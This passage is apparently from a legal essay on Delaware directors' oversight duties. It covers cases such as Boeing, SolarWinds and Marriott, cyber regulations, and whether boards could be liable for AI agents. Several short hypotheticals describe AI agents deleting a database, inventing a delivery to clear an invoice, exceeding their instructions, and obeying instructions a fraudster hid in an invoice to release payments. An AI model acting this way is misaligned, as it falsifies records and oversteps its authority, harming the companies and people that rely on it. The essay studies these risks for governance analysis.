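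In this ruling, a red flag is a warning that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. It must show the need for action so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Zurn found that the shareholders had shown at most yellow flags, which call for caution. These were reports of general risks, or of problems that management was already trying to fix.

Many of the reports concerned business risk. The board knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that suppliers were sending defective parts, and that workers were doing some jobs out of sequence. Any of these could lead to accidents, but none in itself violated positive law (binding statutes and regulations). Zurn quotes an earlier decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Judges largely leave business risks to directors, who must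 weigh costs against benefits. The distinction also matters in the SolarWinds and Marriott cases on cyber risk.

The warnings most closely related to the accident were about missing records. FAA rules required Boeing to record the removal of parts, but the workers who took out the bolts had not done so. Compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 said that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal notices. The shareholders argued that these concerned removals, but could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, so Zurn did not treat the notices as red flags.

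The directors did know about faulty "stamping", in which employees wrongly certify that they completed a production step as required. According to the 2023 report, the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But management had looked for the causes, trained employees and simplified their instructions. Zurn held that the directors had received reports on a continuing problem that management was addressing, and that an unsuccessful remedy does not prove bad faith.

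Other warnings did not support the claim because they were not closely enough linked to the harm. The directors had heard about debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against employees who worked on safety certification, but the shareholders did not allege that any of these contributed to the blowout. The shareholders claimed that the loss followed from the directors' failure to act, so they had to point to a warning of misconduct similar to what caused the loss, and knowing that workers sometimes leave tools in an aircraft does not put a board on notice that they are leaving out bolts.

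Zurn was also concerned that if a long record of safety reports could prove that directors had ignored safety, the law would turn reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Other boards might then ask for fewer reports. Boeing's lawyers put it more bluntly: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing and the individual defendants, conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed records of an engaged board can be critical to its defence.

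This reasoning is persuasive, but the ruling may encourage boards to evade their duty in a different way, by never asking for details. A vague report of letters from the FAA protected the directors better than one that explained the letters would have. A board that deliberately avoided details would risk liability for having no genuine system, although a shareholder would have to find evidence of that intent.

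### Breaking the law for profit

A good reporting system does not protect directors who use it to decide which laws to break. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), shareholders of a coal company sued after an explosion killed 29 miners. They alleged that the chief executive, who dominated the board, had knowingly disregarded safety law to save money. The court found it plausible that the company's leaders had knowingly treated violations as part of the business. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines.

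Boeing's shareholders tried a version of this argument in the second case. They said the board had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn replied that the targets themselves broke no law, and that Boeing had several times delayed planned production increases because of defects or regulators' orders. A demanding target was a business decision, even though it may have made factory mistakes more likely.

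The boundary is less clear when a board intends to stop a violation but delays doing so. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. The bank's directors allegedly let an illegal practice continue for about a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the revenue, though they had not ignored the warnings about it. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that this delay could support an inference of bad faith.

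McCormick also held that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could together amount to one. Boeing's shareholders had far more warnings to combine. The two decisions may be consistent, since the bank's directors allegedly chose revenue over compliance while Boeing's were trying to improve safety. But Yim and colleagues think the Boeing ruling defines directors' liability more narrowly, and a board that receives an ambiguous complaint would be unwise to assume that courts will follow it.

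### Officers, and boards that know and do nothing

Employees usually bring problems to officers before anyone tells the board. CCH notes that until 2023, Delaware courts had not decided whether officers also owe a duty of oversight. In a January 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that they do. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had allowed a culture of harassment to develop and had harassed employees himself.

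An officer's duty usually covers the part of the company they run. A head of human resources, for example, must make a good-faith effort to learn about harassment and must deal with red flags or report them upward, but would not normally have to monitor kitchen safety. A shareholder who sues an officer for breaching this duty must show bad faith, as in a suit against a director.

In a second ruling, the court accepted that the McDonald's directors had probably learned of red flags, but it ruled in their favor because they had responded with a series of corrective measures. In a third ruling, the court dismissed the whole case, including the claim against Fairhurst, because the board was not itself at risk of liability and could therefore decide whether to sue him.

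The directors of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, were less successful. Shareholders alleged that two of the company's top agents had drugged and raped women at company events over several years. On 16 January, McCormick (2026) allowed claims against the directors to proceed in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*. The company had a code of conduct, an anonymous hotline and a compliance committee that met every two weeks, but it had no express procedure for reporting complaints of sexual misconduct to the board.

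Some complaints reached the directors anyway. According to the shareholders, twenty survivors reported assaults to one director, who raised the subject at two board meetings. In April 2022 she passed on advice from the company's outside lawyers to commission an independent investigation. The board instead had five company employees investigate. Its governance committee then decided not to nominate her for re-election, and little else changed until survivors sued the company in February 2023.

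Shareholders made a more direct claim against Glenn Sanford, the founder and chair, alleging that he covered up the assaults because he earned money from the agents' sales. That would be active disloyalty, whereas the other directors allegedly knew about the assaults and failed to act in good faith. McCormick had to assume these allegations were true when deciding the motion, but the ruling still shows why it matters who runs an investigation. The court could infer that eXp's directors were trying to contain the problem, whereas it saw McDonald's directors trying to fix theirs.

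### How a shareholder gets into court

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim as a derivative suit without first asking the board to sue must show "demand futility", meaning that at least half the directors could not have considered such a request impartially. The shareholder can show this of a director who gained personally from the wrongdoing, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or is too close to someone who gained from it or faces such liability.

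In oversight cases, shareholders mostly argue that directors can't impartially decide whether the company should sue because they are likely to be liable themselves. Before shareholders can question witnesses or demand internal emails, they must plead specific facts suggesting that each of these directors acted in bad faith. If they fail, their claims against other people fail too. Zurn dismissed the claims against 13 Boeing officers without deciding what the officers had done, because the board was able to decide whether to sue them.

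This obstacle may disappear if the company goes bankrupt, since someone else can then take control of its claims. For example, the administrator of the bankruptcy plan for Teligent, a generic drug maker, sued its former directors and officers. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025) call this a rare direct action in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*. On 2 September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed oversight claims to proceed. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, emphasises the compliance obligations of officers as well as directors. A plaintiff who does not have to show demand futility generally needs to plead only a "reasonably conceivable" claim, which is much easier.

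Other shareholders get most of their evidence through Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* describes how these requests often lead to a separate lawsuit before the main one begins. The records can help either side. In *Marchand*, minutes that didn't mention food safety supported the claim, while Boeing's records let its directors answer selective quotations with the full reports.

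In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed which company records shareholders can obtain. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they are generally limited to formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors in connection with board actions. A report the board received and did nothing about may not clearly count as one of these documents, although it could be the best evidence of a red flag. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent, but a shareholder who also wants emails will usually have to show a compelling need.

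Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes the legislation as a response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some prominent companies leaving Delaware. The legislation will probably make minutes more important. Directors can use careful minutes to show that they discussed a problem, but they will find it hard to explain why the minutes omit one. When eXp's minutes did not mention the assaults, McCormick observed that either the directors had not discussed them or someone had deliberately left the discussion out.

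### The Blue Bell trial

Nearly all oversight claims are dismissed or settled. The claims against Meta's leaders over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, for example, were settled. *Marchand* made possible the first full trial of oversight claims, which began on 24 February 2026, almost eleven years after the outbreak, and finished in late March with expert testimony.

After the 2019 ruling, a committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the claims and decided that the company should pursue them itself. In 2024 it returned them to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022. The company then argued that a $60 million settlement of another lawsuit about the outbreak had released the claims, but the court rejected that argument in December 2025. Blue Bell's leaders had no directors' insurance for the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).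 At many other companies, insurers have paid for the settlement.

At trial, the estate had to prove bad faith, whereas in 2019 Marchand only had to allege facts from which a court could infer it. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, but reported that their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper system for reporting and monitoring red flags. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its judgment could provide the first detailed guidance on what evidence proves bad faith once directors have testified.

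### Is the duty too weak or too broad?

Some critics think the duty hardly constrains directors. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who now sits on Blue Bell's board, told Bloomberg Law that *Caremark* set the bar so high that nobody expected a board to be caught by it. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggested that the Blue Bell court could explain what companies must do and still set a standard "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite". The second Boeing ruling partly supports this criticism. The directors received reports for years about a compliance problem that was not improving, and the court considered it enough that management kept working on it.

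Defenders of the high bar argue that after an accident, it is easy to pick out the one report that predicted it, even if directors read it among hundreds of others. They also argue that a court that punished every poor response would be deciding how much companies should spend on each risk, and that competent people might refuse to serve on boards. The duty can also have effects without a court judgment. Directors of Cencora, a drug distributor accused of ignoring suspicious opioid orders, settled for $111 million, and the Meta case settled for $190 million. The first Boeing case led to a safety committee that met regularly, though it did not prevent the blowout.

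Others complain that the duty has grown too large. In December 2025, in a case about the company Credit Glory, the Court of Chancery refused to let a shareholder recover $1.6 million that an officer's harassment of employees had cost the company. The court warned of "doctrinal sprawl" if fiduciary law took over disputes that employment law already covers. The claim was for disloyalty, not poor oversight, but the warning applies more widely. Some companies and their lawyers also say the prospect of such suits is a reason to incorporate in Texas or Nevada.

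In the eXp case, McCormick answered the Credit Glory decision by reasoning that the duty of loyalty has never been limited to particular subjects, because directors and officers must always act in the company's interests. Courts have long applied the duty to embezzlement and insider trading, which other laws also prohibit. But McCormick refused to create a new duty of oversight for eXp's controlling shareholders.

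The complaint that the duty is too broad is stronger when it concerns the range of subjects covered than when it concerns the degree of fault required. Courts have applied the duty to ice cream, aircraft, bank fees and sexual assault, but in each case they still looked for directors who made no real effort to learn about a central risk, or who knew of a serious violation and chose not to stop it. *Brewer v. Turner* comes closest to requiring less fault, because the court treated a slow response as possible evidence that directors chose not to stop a violation.

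## What have the cases and rules on cyber risk settled?

Before AI agents, cyberattacks confronted boards with a technical risk that few directors understood well. Shareholders have sued directors over data breaches since the 2010s, and regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules that specifically mention the board. Delaware's courts have asked very little of directors in data breach cases, but some of the regulators ask for much more.

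### SolarWinds and its one briefing

SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer systems. Its main product, Orion, needs access to those systems to work. According to a shareholder complaint, Russian hackers broke into Orion's development environment as early as January 2019 and later hid malicious code in its updates. Customers installed the updates as usual, which let the hackers into the customers' systems. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020 and said it had affected up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

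SolarWinds shareholders claimed that the company's directors had failed in bad faith to oversee cybersecurity. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery had to accept their allegations as true at that stage. They alleged that the full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company going public in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack. The two board committees responsible for the subject allegedly did not report to the board about it during that time either.

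One of them, the nominating and governance committee, heard a briefing from management in February 2019. The executives said the risk was serious because the company had access to so many customers' systems, but that hackers had so far treated it only as a "target of opportunity". They reported that SolarWinds had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. The committee discussed the briefing and added cybersecurity to its charter two months later. It planned to return to risk management the following January, with cybersecurity as a possible topic, but never scheduled the meeting. Minutes that the company produced only after the suit began suggest that the audit committee discussed cybersecurity in April 2020, but Glasscock said the minutes would not have changed the result.

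In November 2019, an outsider emailed the company's IT staff to warn them that the password "solarwinds123", which dated from 2017, was still in use.

Glasscock dismissed the case. The password was "farcical", but nobody had told the directors about it, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. A security strategist had criticised the company's defences in 2017, but to executives rather than directors, and before SolarWinds went public. The shareholders also called the February briefing a red flag. Glasscock saw it as "an instance of oversight", because it described a general threat and included no request for the committee to act.

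The shareholders' better argument was that the board had gone a long time without hearing from its committees about cyber risk. Glasscock called the reporting "subpar" and thought a prudent director would have worried about hearing nothing. But the board had given the job to genuine committees, and failing to ask them for a report was at most careless. SolarWinds' charter had an exculpation clause, so the directors could not be held liable for damages for carelessness. The shareholders also did not explain in their complaint what the committees should have told the board, or how that would have limited the damage.

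In May 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, in a one-paragraph order that adopted Glasscock's reasons without adding any.

The SolarWinds directors did only slightly more about cybersecurity than Blue Bell's directors had done about food safety. Two committee charters and one set of slides were enough to get the SolarWinds claim dismissed, at least where the shareholders could not point to a law the company had broken.

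### Breaking the law and misjudging a risk

Glasscock gave great weight to the absence of a legal violation. Suppose the manufacturer's directors must choose between spending $1 million and $3 million a year on security. No statute sets the right amount, and the extra $2 million has to come from elsewhere in the budget. After a breach, either figure will look too low. A judge who ruled on the choice would be doing the board's job with the benefit of hindsight, and exculpation would give directors little protection if shareholders could relabel every such misjudgment as disloyalty.

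If a statute requires two-step login for everyone who can release payments, the rule applied in the Massey case bars directors from choosing to pay the fine instead, even if it would cost less than the software. If they learn that the company has not installed the software and do nothing, a court can infer bad faith without deciding how much security is enough.

The SolarWinds shareholders cited a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange and 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on cybersecurity. The SEC's guidance covered what companies disclose to investors, and nobody alleged that the exchange's guide was binding.

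When Glasscock wrote the opinion, no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, but he could imagine an extreme case in which one might. He doubted, without deciding, that a crime by outsiders is connected closely enough to anything the board did to hold directors liable. He also assumed, rather than decided, that directors have a known duty to act on cybersecurity at all. Yet he called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers. The boards of those companies therefore ought to monitor it, but it is not settled whether shareholders can sue if they don't.

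*Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk*, a law firm's summary of SolarWinds by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, suggests that where laws or regulations govern a company's security practices, a court might treat poor cyber oversight as a failure of legal compliance rather than a business misjudgment. SolarWinds therefore offers directors less reassurance as legislatures pass more cyber rules.

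### The weakness that Marriott bought

*Firemen’s Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (Will, 2021) shows how much a shareholder has to prove even when a regulator has found a violation. The case, decided eleven months before SolarWinds, was brought against the directors of Marriott, which agreed in November 2015 to buy Starwood, a rival hotel chain, in a $13 billion deal. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since July 2014. Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but, according to the complaint, ordered no specific review of Starwood's security before the purchase. Five days after signing the deal, Starwood disclosed that malware had infected payment terminals at 54 of its hotels.

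The deal closed in September 2016. Marriott found the intruders two years later, and in November 2018 announced that they had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

In February 2017 management told the board that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment-card industry's security standard or to encrypt card data throughout its payment systems. Managers promised to start fixing this immediately and presented recommendations from PwC. The full board did not hear about the work again for a year. The judge, Lori Will, thought the repairs were probably too slow in hindsight. But the directors had no reason to suspect that management was failing to make them, and Will wrote that the difference between a flawed effort and a deliberate failure was "one of extent and intent".

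The shareholder also argued that Starwood's weak systems were illegal. Missing the payment standard broke no law, however, because card companies impose it by contract. The British data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million over the breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was stronger evidence of a violation. Will held that this did not help either, because the complaint had no specific facts to show that the directors knew of a violation and let it continue. The claim that Marriott told its guests too late failed for a similar reason. The board learned of malware in September 2018, but by the shareholder's own account, the company first discovered in November that the hackers might have taken personal data.

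A shareholder therefore has to prove more than that the company broke the law. A board told in a report that "our card security needs improvement" is in a safer legal position than one also told "and this violates the GDPR", although the second board is better informed. Under the second Boeing ruling, vague reports also put a board in a safer position.

The court never decided whether Marriott's board should have examined Starwood's security before buying it, because the shareholder sued about ten weeks after the three-year time limit expired. The shareholder had asked for company records in January 2019, but a request without a lawsuit did not pause the time limit. Acquirers of companies that use AI agents face the same open question, because they also take over the agents and any credentials those agents were given.

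### What shareholders have recovered

Most derivative suits over data breaches have produced little or no money for the company. The D&O Diary (2019), a blog on directors' and officers' liability, describes the suit against Yahoo's leaders as the first to win a significant sum.

| Company | Outcome of the derivative suit |
|---|---|
| Wyndham, Target | Dismissed |
| Home Depot | Dismissed; during the appeal, the defendants agreed to pay $1.125 million in legal fees |
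| Wendy's | Settled for security reforms and $950,000 in legal fees |
| Yahoo | Settled for $29 million in 2019 |
| Equifax | Settled for $32.5 million; preliminary approval in February 2020 |
| Marriott, SolarWinds | Dismissed |

Yahoo's case was unusual. The shareholders alleged that its leaders knew about enormous breaches long before they told the public and tried to cover them up, and that some sold shares in the meantime. The harm was easy to measure because Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's business, cut $350 million from the price after the breaches became public. Insurers and Verizon paid the $29 million settlement, of which $10.6 million went to the shareholders' lawyers. The directors denied wrongdoing. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported the settlement over the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting agency.

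The $190 million Meta settlement is much larger, but it arose from Facebook letting outsiders obtain its users' data, not from a hack. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 agreement to get users' permission before sharing their data. The shareholders could therefore accuse the directors of letting the company repeatedly break a specific legal commitment. They had sought at least $7 billion and settled after one day of testimony, with insurers paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The largest settlement came in the case with the clearest violation, though settlements don't establish who was right.

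A pending suit against the leaders of Coupang, an online retailer, may show whether that pattern holds for a data breach. Coupang does most of its business in South Korea but is a Delaware corporation. In November 2025 it disclosed a breach affecting more than 33 million customer accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Coupang Executives Hit With Investor Suit Over Record Data Leak* (2026) reports that a shareholder filed a derivative suit in a California federal court on 5 January, alleging that directors and officers let the company operate with inadequate safeguards.

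Five months later, South Korea's privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion about the company. It blamed "inadequate basic safeguards" for exposing the data of about 37.5 million users and imposed a record fine, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea hits Coupang with record US$409 million fine for data breach* (2026). Coupang is contesting the penalties, which The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026) puts at 620 billion won in total. In November a Seoul court ruled against Coupang over a fine of 423 billion won. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) describes that case both as a request for an injunction and as an attempt to annul the fine, so it is unclear how much of the challenge remains.

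Unlike the SolarWinds shareholders, the shareholder in the Coupang case can point to a regulator's finding that the company broke the law. But Marriott's directors avoided liability despite such a finding, so the Coupang suit will probably depend on what the board knew before the breach.

### The SEC's own case against SolarWinds

The SEC also sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, but not the company's directors. The SEC had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual in that job. It mainly alleged that SolarWinds had misled investors, notably through a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong passwords and careful limits on access.

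*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. He found the company's blog posts and press releases about its commitment to security too vague to be fraudulent. The SEC had also claimed, for the first time, that weak security broke a law requiring public companies to keep internal accounting controls. Engelmayer held that the law protects the integrity of financial transactions and does not cover passwords or source code. Only the claims about the website statement survived, and the SEC later conceded that SolarWinds had put in place several of the practices the statement described.

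The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". Tannenbaum and Rudawski link the dismissal to the new administration's focus on outright fraud, and warn that priorities could change again.

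The ending is therefore a poor guide to the law, and Engelmayer's 2024 ruling is a better one. The company's password practices were too remote from the board to support a claim against the directors, but Engelmayer let a fraud claim proceed because the company had published a specific statement about those practices. A company that tells customers "a person reviews every payment our AI makes" has made the same kind of statement, which can be checked against its own logs.

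### Rules that name the board

Since SolarWinds was hacked, several regulators have written binding rules on cyber oversight. The SEC adopted its rules, which cover disclosure, in 2023 and has applied them since that December. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Its annual report must describe how the board oversees cyber risk, which committee is responsible and how that committee learns of the risks.

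These rules require companies to describe their boards' oversight of cyber risk, but they do not require the oversight itself. A board that has never discussed cybersecurity would still need a truthful public description of its oversight, which would be embarrassing. Tannenbaum and Rudawski expect private claimants to use these disclosures against companies even if the SEC brings fewer cases.

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates conduct directly through its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, which covers the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. The department strengthened the regulation in November 2023, and the last of the changes took effect in November 2025. The board, or an appropriate committee, must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with advisers if necessary, and must confirm that the security programme has enough resources. It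 must also regularly review management's reports, and the chief information security officer must report to it in writing at least once a year, so a New York insurer whose directors heard one cyber briefing in 26 months would be breaking the law. Each April the firm must either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or admit that it did not, and its highest-ranking executive must sign.

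The European Union has gone further towards making directors personally answerable. Its NIS2 directive covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, and machinery and vehicle manufacturing. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training. Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable when the organisation breaches its security obligations. For the most important organisations, authorities must also be able, as a last resort, to seek to have a chief executive temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions.

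NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and the consequences a director could face depend on the country. Member states were supposed to apply these laws from October 2024, but many were late, and Germany's came into force only in December 2025.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for the firm's information and communication technology risks. It must approve the firm's strategy for managing those risks, set a budget, and keep its own knowledge up to date through regular training. It must also approve the policy on using outside technology suppliers, whose contracts must include terms set by DORA. National authorities can penalise members of the management body for breaches, subject to conditions in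 national law.

These duties change the Delaware analysis for the companies they cover. When Glasscock asked which law SolarWinds had broken, the shareholders had no good answer. Shareholders of a Delaware company that holds a New York insurance licence could name Part 500, and the annual reports it requires might show what the directors knew. A company outside the scope of Part 500, NIS2 and DORA is still in roughly the same position as SolarWinds. It has a duty to disclose its oversight but wide freedom to decide how much oversight to do.

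### How far the comparison with agents goes

Much of what companies built for cyber risk would work for AI agents with small changes. At SolarWinds, the warning about the password reached the IT staff but went no further. A clerk who notices that the AI agent in accounts payable has changed a supplier's bank details needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs to know which reports go to the audit committee.

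Incident drills can be adapted to AI agents too. Part 500 requires firms to test their response plans at least once a year, with the staff and managers who would have to carry them out. In a drill for accounts payable, the finance department could revoke the agent's credentials, list every payment it had released since a given date, and pay suppliers by hand for a day. Shutting off an agent, unlike shutting out a hacker, may interrupt normal business, so the day of manual payments would test whether anyone still remembers how to make them.

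Disclosure rules apply less clearly to AI agents. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises a company's information systems or the data in them, and it said when adopting the rules that accidents can qualify. If an agent deletes a customer database by mistake, as PocketOS's did, that would probably count. A $3 million payment to the wrong supplier probably would not, because the systems and data remain intact, though the company might have to disclose the loss for other reasons. DORA's definitions are broader and include unplanned events that compromise a firm's systems and harm its services, whether or not anyone attacked it. A European bank will therefore find it harder to treat a malfunctioning agent as outside the cyber rules.

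The comparison with cyber risk is weakest on who caused the harm. Will observed that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator", and Glasscock said the same of SolarWinds. Both judges were describing break-ins by outsiders. An AI agent works for the company, using permissions the company gave it. If it sends a customer false information or records a delivery that never took place, no outsider has committed a crime, and the company would struggle to present itself as the victim of its own software, since Air Canada made a similar argument and lost.

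Prompt injection falls between the two. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice is as much a criminal as the hackers who entered Starwood's database. But the manufacturer decided to let one agent both read strangers' emails and release payments, so a court could connect the loss to the company's own choices more easily than in Marriott's case. The court might still be unable to connect the loss to the board, since the directors may never have heard of the agent.

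In this respect, agents are more like employees than hackers. In the cases about Massey's mines and Boeing's factories, shareholders complained about what the company's own people had done, so the judges did not have to ask whether an outsider's crime broke the link between the board and the harm. This part of the reasoning in the cyber cases may therefore not protect directors when an agent causes the harm.

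The protection for business judgments would still apply in many cases. If an agent loses money by trusting an unreliable supplier, the company has misjudged a risk and has probably broken no law. But agents also do work that the law regulates closely. Engelmayer held that the accounting-controls law did not reach SolarWinds' passwords because the law concerns financial transactions, and paying suppliers is a financial transaction. A public company must have controls that give reasonable assurance that it makes such payments only as management has authorised. It must also keep reasonably accurate books. An agent that invents a delivery to clear an invoice puts a false entry in those books, even if the amount is small and no hacker was involved.

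## Could directors be held liable for failing to oversee AI agents?

No Delaware court has decided whether directors can owe damages for failing to oversee AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no court in the state had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI risk. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, reported the same in June, and no Delaware court appears to have ruled on one since.

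Existing law supports a fairly confident prediction that directors could be held liable, but mainly where an agent broke a law and the directors either knew about it or had never tried to find out.

### The nearest cases

The closest Delaware decision concerns customer data that a parent company allegedly wanted for its AI. Deutsche Telekom controls the wireless carrier T-Mobile US. Jenna Harper, a T-Mobile shareholder, alleged that Deutsche Telekom ran a programme called "sharing is caring", in which its European subsidiaries pooled their customer data so that it could mine the data and improve its machine-learning models. According to Harper, T-Mobile adopted the programme in 2018 and stored both its data and the credentials for accessing it centrally, so an intruder who got into one part of the system could reach much more of it. In August 2021 a hacker found an unprotected router and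 used it to reach more than 100 servers. T-Mobile agreed to pay $500 million to settle the resulting class actions.

In *Harper v. Sievert* (2024), Harper alleged that T-Mobile's directors had disloyally ignored an obvious risk to please the controlling shareholder, Deutsche Telekom. Sam Glasscock, who had also decided the SolarWinds case, ruled on the claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery and called it a new species that appeared to belong to "the genus Caremark". For the purposes of their motion, the defendants conceded that most of the board was not independent of Deutsche Telekom. Glasscock still dismissed the case, because Harper had no specific facts to show that Deutsche Telekom ordered the pooling, that T-Mobile's board ever considered it, or that Deutsche Telekom used T-Mobile's data. Without such facts, she could not excuse her failure to ask the board to sue.

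Her evidence came from public sources, including videos of two presentations and a slide that did not mention T-Mobile. She had never used Section 220 to ask for the company's records. Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile Data Aggregation Concerns Probed by Delaware High Court* (2025) reported that, during the appeal, Justice Karen Valihura said the videos were not enough to support the plaintiff's case. In *Harper v. Sievert* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock had given.

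If the board never discussed an AI agent, a shareholder who knows only that the agent caused a loss would be in much the same position as Harper. The better claim would be that the board had no system at all for learning about the risk. The usual test for such a claim is a substantial likelihood that the directors themselves were liable, and Harper did not argue that her case met it.

In 2026 shareholders also began suing directors over how companies build AI. On 24 April an Adobe shareholder brought a derivative suit in a California federal court against its chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and 13 other current and former directors and officers. According to The D&O Diary, the suit alleges that Adobe trained a family of small language models on datasets that included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and that its leaders knew this and chose to ask forgiveness later. Copyright holders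 then sued the company. The shareholder wants damages for Adobe and changes to its governance.

A Microsoft shareholder filed a similar suit in Washington State on 30 June against 14 directors and officers. The D&O Diary reports that the shareholder alleges they let the company infringe copyrights while concealing this and other problems with its AI products. Leaders of Apple and Alphabet face comparable claims, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* and *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

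These suits concern training data, and a court could decide all of them without discussing AI agents. The suits involving Microsoft and Apple may have little bearing on Delaware law, because Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California. As a group, the suits are closer to the Massey case than to *Marchand*, since the shareholders mostly allege that directors knowingly let the company break the law. Good reporting to the board can hurt the defence against such a claim. The Microsoft shareholder, for example, relies on the allegation that the board received regular reports on AI strategy and approved the key decisions.

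### The case for liability

*AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (Meson, 2026), by a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank, makes the strongest argument for applying the duty of oversight to AI. It calls the decision to deploy AI "a Caremark event" and argues that directors are exposed to liability before anyone switches the tool on. The argument starts from *Marchand*, which requires a board to have its own way of monitoring mission-critical risks. Meson's test is whether an AI system materially affects a risk at the core of the company's business or its legal obligations. Under this test, the duty almost certainly covers AI that decides on credit, screens job applicants, looks for money laundering, underwrites insurance or handles sensitive data at scale.

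An agent that approves loans for a lender would easily qualify. The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent probably would not, because paying suppliers is routine work and the company's main risks come from its products and factories. An agent that signed off safety tests on the manufacturer's pumps could qualify.

The next step in the argument is that an agent's actions count as the company's own. A lender whose agent unlawfully rejects applicants has itself broken the law, so it cannot claim, as SolarWinds and Marriott could, to be the victim of a crime.

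Companies may also be adopting AI faster than they build ways to report on it. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) says it is plausible that even well-governed companies lack the minimum reporting the duty requires. Akin adds that separate checks by individual departments are not enough, and that directors have no regulatory baseline for judging when they have done enough. By contrast, securities rules set requirements for a public company's audit committee.

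*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made harm by agents foreseeable, so a company that deploys an agent ought to know that the agent may exceed its instructions, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. The paper applies the same reasoning to agents that employees use without approval, because directors should have systems that would detect them. Most of the authorities it cites come from negligence law, including Australian and English cases, where what a person ought to have known can be decisive. But a shareholder suing the directors of a Delaware company has to show what they actually knew, or that they knowingly made no effort to learn. The argument therefore helps an injured customer who sues the company more than a shareholder who sues its board.

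### The case against

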